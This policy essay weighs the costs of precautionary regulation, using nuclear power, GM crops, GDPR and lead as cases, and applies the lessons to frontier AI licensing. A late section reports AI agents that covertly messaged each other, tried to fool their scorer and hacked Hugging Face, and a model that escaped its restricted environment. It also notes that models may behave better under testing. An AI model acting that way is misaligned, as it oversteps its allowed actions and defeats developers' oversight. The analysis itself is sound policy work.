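Sceptics often cite nuclear power as an example of overregulation. American reactors became much more expensive to build in the 1970s and 1980s, and sceptics usually blame safety rules. In 2016, Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose rapidly in the United States, rose more slowly in many other countries, and fell in South Korea. Rising costs were therefore avoidable, but regulation was not necessarily the cause, because South Korea also built the same designs repeatedly, which could explain why its costs fell.

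In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues analysed why American nuclear plants had become more expensive to build. More than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. But these causes are hard to separate, because if a new rule changes a design halfway through construction, the wages of idle workers will be recorded as a labour cost.

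American utilities were also losing interest in new reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By September 1974 they had delayed 57 of the 191 that were planned or unfinished, and just over a year later they had deferred 122, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

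Germany's nuclear phase-out is a clearer case, because the government closed reactors that were already working. It shut eight of the country's 17 after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last three closed in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the post-Fukushima closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 version of the study, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the final version, from 2022, they put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from these deaths.

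To justify that cost, the closures would have to prevent very large accidents often. Suppose each accident costs €200 billion, slightly more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. The closures would then be justified only if the eight reactors would otherwise have an accident every 25 to 67 years, or one every 200 to 530 reactor-years (years of operation by a single reactor). By 2011 there had been two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 14,000 reactor-years. German voters may have had other reasons, such as the problem of storing nuclear waste, but as a way to save lives the policy looks like a mistake.

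The harm from delaying genetically modified (GM) crops is less certain. The European Union approved almost no new ones between 1998 and 2004. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies of GM crops, mostly maize, soybeans and cotton. On average, the crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, and cut pesticide use by 37 per cent. The gains were larger in poor countries than in rich ones, so the gains Europe missed were probably smaller than these averages.

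Campaigners for GM crops often cite golden rice, which scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries. The scientists announced the rice in 2000, but no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life because of a decade of delay. But regulation caused only part of the delay, because the first version of the rice contained little beta-carotene and breeders took years to put the trait into varieties that grew well.

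Economists have extensively studied Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since it took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of annual revenue. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 per cent.

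The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages developers also prevents some successful ones. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate that users would eventually lose 32 per cent of the consumer surplus they got from apps.

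The study's main weakness is that it lacks a good comparison. The GDPR covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever it is based, so few apps were unaffected. Critics point out that Google had begun to purge outdated apps in December 2017, and that Apple's store did not shrink in the same way. A survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey covered only developers who had stayed in business, so it may understate the effect.

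Other research has produced similar findings. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, reviewed 31 studies and found modest gains in privacy alongside fewer start-ups and more concentrated markets. Martin and von Grafenstein found significant flaws in some of the best-known papers but still concluded that the law had, on balance, reduced innovation in Europe. However, Janßen and colleagues put no value on the privacy that users gained, so their estimate of what Europeans lost under the law can't establish whether it did more harm than good.

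### What delay has cost

Lead in petrol did harm that was almost impossible to see. American companies began adding it in 1923 to stop engines knocking. The next year five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General reported no good grounds for a ban but called for more research. For the next four decades, the lead and petrol companies paid for most of that research.

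The United States began to phase lead out of petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead, much of it from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points each, or 824 million points in total. The total is uncertain because they calculated it from old blood tests and an assumed relationship between lead and IQ. Parents could not have noticed a child losing two or three points, though drivers could hear the engine knock that lead was added to prevent. In the rule for weighing errors, k was well below one in this case.

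Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898. Britain began regulating dust in some asbestos factories in the early 1930s, and by 1960 researchers had linked asbestos to two kinds of cancer. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain, because it usually appears decades after the victim breathed in the fibres.

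The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of work. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. The agency did not ban chrysotile, the last type in use, until 2024. Sceptics often ask for rules that put this kind of burden on the regulator, and the asbestos case shows that such rules can delay the removal of a dangerous product.

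Governments acted much faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs. They signed before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole. Action on CFCs avoided about 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to a United Nations estimate cited in a slide presentation from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013).

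The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of successful precaution, but it had unusual advantages. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had come to support international limits and expected to sell substitutes. The treaty also required governments to review the controls at least every four years, and they soon replaced the planned cut with a complete phase-out. A ban on a product with no substitute would have been much more expensive and harder to enforce.

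### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

These cases are all famous, and anyone can choose famous cases to suit an argument. Hansen and Tickner tried to be more systematic. They searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts to find cases in which governments had supposedly regulated a danger that did not exist. They found 88, judged only four to be genuine false alarms, and concluded that the fear of false alarms "is misplaced".

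About a third of the 88 cases turned out to involve real risks, such as acid rain. In roughly another third, scientists had not settled whether the risk was real. In some of the remaining cases, governments had never regulated. For example, a small study in 1998 led many parents to fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, but health agencies continued to recommend it. In others, critics had looked at only one of several risks, or reducing one risk would have increased another.

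The four genuine false alarms were:

- the American government's attempt in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which the United States required from 1977 because officials wrongly believed it caused cancer in people
- the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs
- a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

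Of the cases on the list, only saccharin and irradiation involved restrictions on a product. The swine flu programme promoted a technology, and the maize decision concerned a farming plan. The list therefore contains very few examples of the regulation that sceptics complain about.

This is largely because of how Hansen and Tickner define a false alarm. A case counts only if scientists later had "high confidence" that the product did not pose the suspected risk at all. A rule that costs $1 billion and prevents one death from a real hazard would not count. Neither would a delay to a good medicine with some side effects, so almost none of the harm that Peltzman measured could appear on their list. Nuclear power was among the 88, but they rejected it partly because rising costs had also discouraged new reactors. A sceptic would reply that regulation was one reason costs rose.

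The selection of cases causes problems for both sides. Most of the 88 cases came from four works, one of them by Wildavsky, and an alarm had to be well known for a critic to write about it. Hansen and Tickner show that those writers often exaggerated, which discredits the writers but does not establish how often regulators overreact. A list of alarms also cannot include products that nobody developed because approval looked too expensive.

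Hansen and Tickner also say that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Their review is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume, published in 2001, contained only ignored warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of false alarms but received none they considered suitable. Comparing two collections compiled for different purposes cannot show which error is more common.

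A precaution can be justified even if the feared harm never arrives. The swine flu vaccination programme cost $135 million, while the 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion and killed about 70,000 people there. If the vaccine had been fully effective and harmless, the programme would have been worth its cost with only a 2 per cent chance of another such pandemic. But the vaccine was not harmless, and some people died after receiving it. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the danger was clearer. This might have avoided most of the harm, but others feared that distribution would then take too long.

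### What the record can show about AI

The record of past regulation is most useful for ordinary AI products, such as a program that reads X-rays or screens job applicants, because people have regulated similar products before and a mistake can do only limited harm. The evidence from drugs and apps suggests that expensive requirements will reduce the number of new products, including some good ones. Regulators should also expect to give too much weight to visible harms and too little to hidden ones. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, it will make the news, but a gradual decline in pupils' ability to write may be as hard to notice as the loss of a few IQ points.

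The record cannot show whether regulators are too cautious in general, because researchers choose cases where something went wrong and can rarely compare two countries that differ only in their rules. Britain served as a rough comparison for American drug regulation, but there may be no comparison for a powerful AI model available everywhere at once.

The harms in the record were also all limited. Asbestos and leaded petrol did terrible damage, but people survived to measure it and change the law. If a possible harm is 1,000 times as large as the benefit, society should refuse any product with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of causing it. Even if 100 earlier technologies had each carried the same risk and none had caused such a disaster, the chance for each could still be as high as 3 per cent. The safety record of earlier technologies is therefore far too short to rule out a risk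 of this kind, and it can't show that the risk exists either.

### Should AI models need approval like drugs?

Several experts have proposed regulating frontier AI as the FDA regulates drugs. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested it to Congress in 2023, at the hearing where Altman asked for licences. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine what such a system would require. They call it "approval regulation", in which a company must test its product and the regulator decides from the results whether the company may go ahead.

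Because a regulator can refuse approval, companies run more tests than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's methods. A drug company also needs the agency to approve its future drugs, so it has good reason not to deceive the agency about the current one. An AI company that releases several models a year would have a similar incentive. Libertarian critics argue that liability suits and existing law are enough, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval works alongside liability in medicine and other fields.

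They are more doubtful about how well the drug model fits AI. A drug is the same molecule in every patient, but an AI model can change after its release, when a customer trains it further or connects it to new tools. The regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval. It could not possibly review every change, but if it reviewed none, someone could make a harmless model dangerous after it was approved.

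Testing is a bigger difficulty. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and how many patients they need to estimate its frequency. Nobody has a comparable list of warning signs for a catastrophe caused by AI, or a large sample of past cases. Testers can try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but they tend to test for what they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also behave better during a test than afterwards, a problem that liver tests do not have.

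Some dangers of AI could arise before anyone asks for approval. A failed drug usually harms no one while it sits on a shelf, but thieves could copy the weights of an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would have to approve large training runs as well as releases. The regulator would also need to detect companies that train models secretly or abroad. This detection may be possible because training a frontier model takes so much computing, at least while it remains so expensive.

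Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its requirements. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. An AI regulator that approved models on the promise of later studies might not receive them either.

Delay would be a serious drawback of FDA-style approval for AI. The FDA's average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to figures that Grabowski and colleagues admit are crude. A 27-month wait would have moved GPT-4's release from March 2023 to June 2025, when the model was already obsolete. The FDA now usually aims to finish its reviews in six to ten months, but even that is a long time in AI, and the trials before a review take years.

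A government could limit this harm by copying the American drug law of 1938 without the requirement to prove effectiveness that was added in 1962. A company would have to show that its model was not dangerously capable or insecure, but not that it worked well, and could release it if the agency did not object within 60 days. Peltzman's evidence counts much less against such a system, because he measured the additional effect of the 1962 law. But if the agency cannot test models meaningfully within 60 days, it will let through some that are dangerous or insecure.

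Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the conditions for effective approval of frontier models might not yet exist, though governments could develop them. Regulators could learn what to measure through lighter rules on reporting and testing. American drug regulation developed this way over more than half a century, starting with a 1906 law that allowed officials only to remove bad medicines already on sale.

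But Congress passed the stricter laws of 1938 and 1962 after disasters. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, many of them children, and the 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster. Carpenter and Ezell accept that this gradual method is flawed for the most severe AI risks, since a country might learn what to regulate from a disaster it can't recover from. For those risks, they write, stricter rules may be needed from the start.

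## Why might catastrophic risks justify controls in advance?

Supporters of controlling catastrophic risks in advance make four main arguments. They say that some companies couldn't pay for the damage they cause, some damage can't be undone, small risks accumulate, and competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. That reason is weaker if the company is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too small to cover the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. This person can lose at most $30,000, so the other $70,000 of damage gives them no further reason to prevent the accident.

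Dean Ball applied the point to AI in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a May 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional. He imagined a criminal using one of Anthropic's models for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic was worth $800 billion. Suppose such a company could spend $2 billion on safeguards that would cut the chance of the attack by 0.1 percentage points.

- Society would gain 0.001 × $5 trillion, or $5 billion.
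- The company would gain 0.001 × $800 billion, or $0.8 billion.

The safeguards are worth more than twice their cost, but a company that cares only about profit will not buy them. Ball says companies have "little incentive" to avoid such disasters. This is a slight overstatement, since the company in this example would still pay up to $0.8 billion for the same reduction in risk. Ball makes this argument even though he opposes almost every other proposal for regulating AI.

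Shavell's model shows why the company spends too little on care. Let x be its spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm and A the company's assets. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible, while the company minimises x + p(x)A. If A is smaller than L, another dollar of care saves the company less than it saves society. The company will also take on projects whose expected harm exceeds their value. If releasing a model is worth $3 billion and carries a 0.1 per cent chance of the $5 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $5 billion. The company expects to pay only $0.8 billion of that, so it releases the model.

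Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, where a company pays only if it was careless. Suppose a court would accept the $2 billion of safeguards as proper care, and that without them the chance of disaster is 0.3 per cent. The company then buys the safeguards, because they free it from its whole expected payment of $2.4 billion. If the chance is 0.2 per cent, the expected payment is only $1.6 billion and the company does not buy them. This assumes that a court can tell what proper care would have been, which is hard for a technology that has never caused such a disaster.

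A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still oppose licensing, because Shavell considers several remedies besides regulation. Governments could require companies to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets, or make parent companies liable. He also warns that safety rules depend on the regulator's ability to write them well, and that they do not charge companies for the risk that remains.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that both remedies can keep people with few assets from taking part. Insurance also weakens the incentive to take care if the insurer can't observe what the customer does. A fully insured power company, for example, might train its reactor staff less well than one that stood to lose its own money. And $5 trillion is several times the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurance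 companies.

Sceptics can also point out that companies ignore benefits to other people as well as harms. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, while customers got most of the rest. This is a good reason to worry that companies will develop too few new products, but keeping so small a share doesn't encourage them to spend more on making those products safe.

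### Damage that nobody can undo

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published an article on decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but it can't restore the valley once it has been flooded. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value".

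Suppose an irreversible step has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 60. A government could take the step now, or wait until it knows which result to expect and take the step only if it expects a gain. Waiting reduces the step's value by 10 per cent.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 | 3 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.9 × (0.9 × 10) | 8.1 |
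| Wait and learn nothing | 0.9 × 3 | 2.7 |

The step is worth taking on average, but taking it now is a mistake if the government can soon find out whether it is safe. This holds even if the government has no special dislike of risk and the test it uses is weak. If a test never flagged a safe product as dangerous and caught only one dangerous product in ten, waiting would be worth 3.24, which is still better than acting now.

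But waiting is worse than acting if people learn nothing from it. Wildavsky and Thierer think people learn about a technology mainly by using it, and some AI developers agree. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a company has to release a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. If he is right, developers who keep a model in the laboratory for a year may understand it little better at the end.

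A company can avoid some of this difficulty by releasing a model in stages. If it sells access to a model running on its own computers, it can start with a few customers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can't withdraw the model once it has published the weights. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week people had posted them on several websites. The argument from option value is therefore much stronger against publishing the weights of a dangerous model than against selling access to it.

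Delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a medicine. In the example, if the loss from waiting exceeded two-thirds of the step's value, it would be better to act at once, even if the government could learn the whole truth by waiting. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports a delay while somebody does the research, but not a permanent ban, which would never use the option it had preserved.

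### Risks that accumulate

A 1 per cent chance of disaster may look acceptable if the reward is large. But if people take such a chance 50 times, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5 per cent

In 2014, Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued for precaution against risks of ruin. If a hundred people each gamble once and one goes bankrupt, the other 99 keep their winnings, but if one person gambles a hundred times, a single bankruptcy wipes out all earlier winnings and ends the game. The average result for the group is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to the repeat gambler. They concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for local harms, but that society should refuse any risk of ruin that could spread across the world, however high the average return.

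The figure of 39.5 per cent assumes that the risk is the same for each attempt and that the attempts are independent. If people learned enough to halve the risk after every attempt, the total over 50 attempts would be only about 2 per cent. The attempts would not be independent if the 1 per cent expressed a doubt about whether a whole kind of technology can cause ruin at all. Suppose the first use will cause ruin if any use can. The total risk is then 1 per cent, however many times people use the technology.

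Ruinous risks are also hard to identify. Taleb and colleagues classed genetically modified crops as a ruinous risk but not small-scale nuclear power, and many biologists thought they were wrong about the crops. A rule that allows no trade-offs depends heavily on who decides which risks are ruinous. Refusing a technology might also lead to ruin, for example if the technology would have stopped a pandemic.

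In a 2009 article on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman presented a "dismal theorem", which shows that expected harm can be unlimited if the probability of very bad outcomes falls slowly enough as they get worse. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a harm of 1 unit, a 1 in 200 chance of 2 units, a 1 in 400 chance of 4 units, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 0.01 to the expected harm, so the total has no limit. If the chance fell to a third at each step instead of a half, the total would be only 0.03. Weitzman argued that scientists know too little about extreme warming to rule out the slower fall, so an economist who leaves out the extreme cases may be leaving out most of the expected harm.

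Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only if the probabilities fall slowly enough and the harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. People who weighed harm this way would give up almost everything they had to remove a minute chance of an asteroid strike, and nobody does. In the example, if no harm can exceed 64 units, only seven possibilities remain and the expected harm is 0.07 units. Weitzman had already accepted that harm must have some limit, but he thought the answer would still depend on where an economist set it, and there are almost no data to guide that choice.

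The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction would be extremely valuable, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. In a 2013 article he supposed that the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ human lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save at least 100 million lives on average. Some philosophers deny that preventing a future person's existence is a loss comparable to a death. The argument is also hard to apply to actual laws, because nobody can measure a law's effect on the probability of extinction to eight decimal places, and a law that made a lasting global tyranny slightly more likely could do as much damage as it prevented.

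In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Banning glass and metal would have been hopeless. He thought such a world might need almost total surveillance and a much stronger global authority, though he presented this as a possibility to consider, not as a plan. To many sceptics, surveillance and authority on that scale sound like a catastrophe in themselves. The analogy also shows only that such a technology is possible, and nobody knows how to estimate how many there are.

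### Competition that punishes care

The fourth argument explains why companies might ignore a danger that they understand. Suppose two AI companies are competing for a market worth $100 billion. If they take equal care, each has an even chance of winning it, but a company that rushes while its rival is careful wins 80 per cent of the time. Each company that rushes adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each of them $100 billion. A company can then expect the following, in billions of dollars:

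| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50 | 15 |
| Company rushes | 75 | 40 |

Rushing pays better whatever the rival does, so both companies rush and expect $40 billion each. Each would expect more if both were careful, so a law that slowed them both would make them richer and the public safer. A company in this position might sincerely ask for regulation even though it would not slow down alone.

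In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more general model of such races. They found that the danger usually grows with the number of competitors, and can also grow when competitors know more about one another's progress. The second finding is a problem for proposals that would make companies publish more.

The result depends on how much the companies stand to lose. If the disaster would cost each of them $800 billion instead of $100 billion, rushing against a careful rival is worth $80 billion minus an expected loss of $40 billion, or $40 billion. Being careful is worth $50 billion, and it is also the better choice if the rival rushes. Large companies that believed in the danger would therefore not race. Supporters of regulation answer that beliefs differ, and that the most optimistic company determines how fast the others move. A company that estimates the extra risk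 at 0.5 per cent would expect to lose only $4 billion by rushing.

A more difficult objection is that a law binds only the companies within its reach. If American developers have to slow down and Chinese ones don't, the law may allow the Chinese developers to win. Supporters then need either an agreement between governments or an American lead long enough that developers can use some of it to work on safety. The argument from races is strongest where all the serious competitors are subject to the same law.

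### An early case for regulating frontier AI

Anderljung and colleagues brought several of these concerns together in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They thought frontier AI presented three problems that most software does not.

An AI model may have dangerous abilities that nobody expected. Its general performance improves fairly smoothly as developers use more computation, but particular skills can appear suddenly, and testers can't try every possible task. Users keep finding new abilities after release, sometimes just by asking a model to reason step by step. Safeguards are unreliable because people find ways round them. Abilities also spread from one developer to others. Two years after Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, other researchers had released a model of similar ability for anyone to use.

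A developer that doesn't know what a model can do can't build the right safeguards, and by the time someone discovers the danger, criminals and hostile governments may have a copy. Rules for hospitals or banks wouldn't reach these users. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted controls during development as well as at release. They proposed safety standards, reports to a regulator, tests by outside experts and some means of enforcement, possibly including licensing.

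Public-choice economists would notice that the 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could expect to be among the first to get licences. Others came from universities and research institutes, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that too much regulation could stifle innovation. The main weakness of their case in 2023 was a lack of evidence. They accepted that the models then in use did not appear dangerous enough to threaten public safety on the scale they had in mind, and were asking governments to prepare for the next models.

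### What the 2026 evidence shows about misuse

The abilities that Anderljung and colleagues listed included a capacity for catastrophic cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely, and gave it to selected companies so that they could repair their software first. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any of them before April 2025.

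Single exercises do not show that a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also used a simulated company network. Taking it over required 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the network was an easy target, because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, and that nobody yet knew how it would do against good defences.

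Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found them partly right. On about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend. Its lead in finding new weaknesses was less clear. Companies that used it reported many more serious flaws in their software, but they had also been given a great deal of free computing to look for them. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, the model found one minor flaw.

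AI's cyber abilities have improved faster than AISI forecast. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and the spring's models improved faster still, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

AISI partly answered the question about good defences on 1 December, when it published results from a much harder test called Zero Energy. The test's builders had followed many of the usual security recommendations and had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports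 that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that the quickest took under five and a half hours and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the test and had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

This test was run without OpenAI's safeguards, so it shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what anyone could do with an equally capable open model that had no safeguards. It doesn't show what the public could do with the two models tested. The testers' surprise also supports both sides, because Anderljung and colleagues had predicted that dangerous abilities would arrive unexpectedly, and Hayek's followers had predicted that officials would not foresee them.

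Outside the laboratory, attackers were using cheaper tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly combined hacking software with open models or illegally resold access. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Earlier that month the agency's head had predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, likewise blaming old flaws that attackers can now find on an enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

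The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) a week after calling the attacks familiar. The two statements are compatible, because the first described what criminals were doing with widely available tools and the second came out on the day of the Zero Energy results. If abilities spread as quickly as they have in the past, the gap between the two may soon close.

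This is strong evidence that AI can help people do serious damage, and Ball's $5 trillion attack scenario looks less far-fetched than it would have in 2023. It is weaker evidence for licensing. Licensing the next frontier model would not have withdrawn the open models that attackers used in the autumn, and better security would have stopped most of the attacks. Licensing might still keep a model like GPT-6.2 Astra from criminals long enough for people to find and repair the software flaws it could exploit.

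### What it shows about loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system does something its developers did not want and could not readily prevent, whereas misuse requires a person with a bad purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI was using hacking tasks to test agents built on its models when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined the attack.

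METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task. METR's investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to other AI models, which were often unreliable. But they saw more than a thousand of the agents' records, so there is little doubt about the main events.

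METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies besides the one in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes early versions of Mythos taking reckless and unauthorised actions to achieve goals users had set. One escaped from a restricted environment and then published details of how it did so.

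These incidents show that agents can break rules, cooperate on a large scale and harm outsiders while pursuing an ordinary goal, but not that the agents wanted power or freedom for its own sake. A follower of Wildavsky could argue that the attack lasted a few days, killed nobody and taught OpenAI a good deal, which is how trial and error should work. That defence is reasonable for July's agents, but it becomes less reasonable as agents become more capable.

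The attack also happened during a company's internal tests, so a regulator who examined models only before their release would have acted too late, as Carpenter and Ezell had feared. Preventing such an incident would require rules on how companies test their models, which would be far more intrusive than approving a finished product.

### How far the evidence reaches towards extinction

Humanity would survive even a $5 trillion cyberattack. To threaten everyone, AI would have to do something much worse, such as helping someone make a disease that no country could contain, or acquiring so much power that people could no longer switch it off. The cyber tests measured neither. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, which is what someone worried about extinction would most want to know.

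Someone can therefore consistently accept the danger of misuse and doubt the danger from AI itself. Ball supports laws against catastrophic misuse because he has seen models that could help to attack hospitals and power stations, and he expects biological weapons to become a real problem soon. But he doubts that AI itself will want to kill or enslave people, and he opposes a pause in its development.

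Supporters of stricter controls reply that nobody can wait for direct evidence of extinction. That is true of every imaginable way for the world to end, so it can't show which of them justify a law. Indirect evidence can help a little. Suppose someone thought there was a 1 per cent chance that people would permanently lose control of AI, and considered an incident like July's twice as likely if that was going to happen as if it wasn't. The incident should raise their estimate to about 2 per cent. Someone who started at 20 per cent and reasoned the same way should now be at about 33 per cent, so the two would be further apart than before.

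## Is the precautionary principle a usable rule?

Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 2 per cent will disagree with someone who puts it at 33 per cent about the value of a law to prevent it. The precautionary principle is attractive partly because it seems to let a government act without first settling the odds, but only some versions do, and those versions have other problems.

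### Weak and strong forms

In its weak forms, the principle means only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The best-known weak form is in the *Rio Declaration*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" should not be a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". A government can accept this and still reject any particular law, because it must still decide whether that law is worth its cost.

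Strong forms of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until someone shows it is safe. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that governments should prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". The Wingspread participants came close to this when they put the burden of proof on the proponent, but did not specify what the proponent had to prove.

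The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished four versions, which would lead to quite different policies for an AI model that might help hackers:

| Version | What the government does |
|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | It may regulate the model although nobody has proved the danger |
| Margin of safety | It keeps the model's abilities well below the level at which testers have found danger |
| Best available technology | It requires the best known safeguards, unless the developer shows there is no appreciable risk |
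| Prohibition | It bans the model, unless the developer shows there is no appreciable risk |

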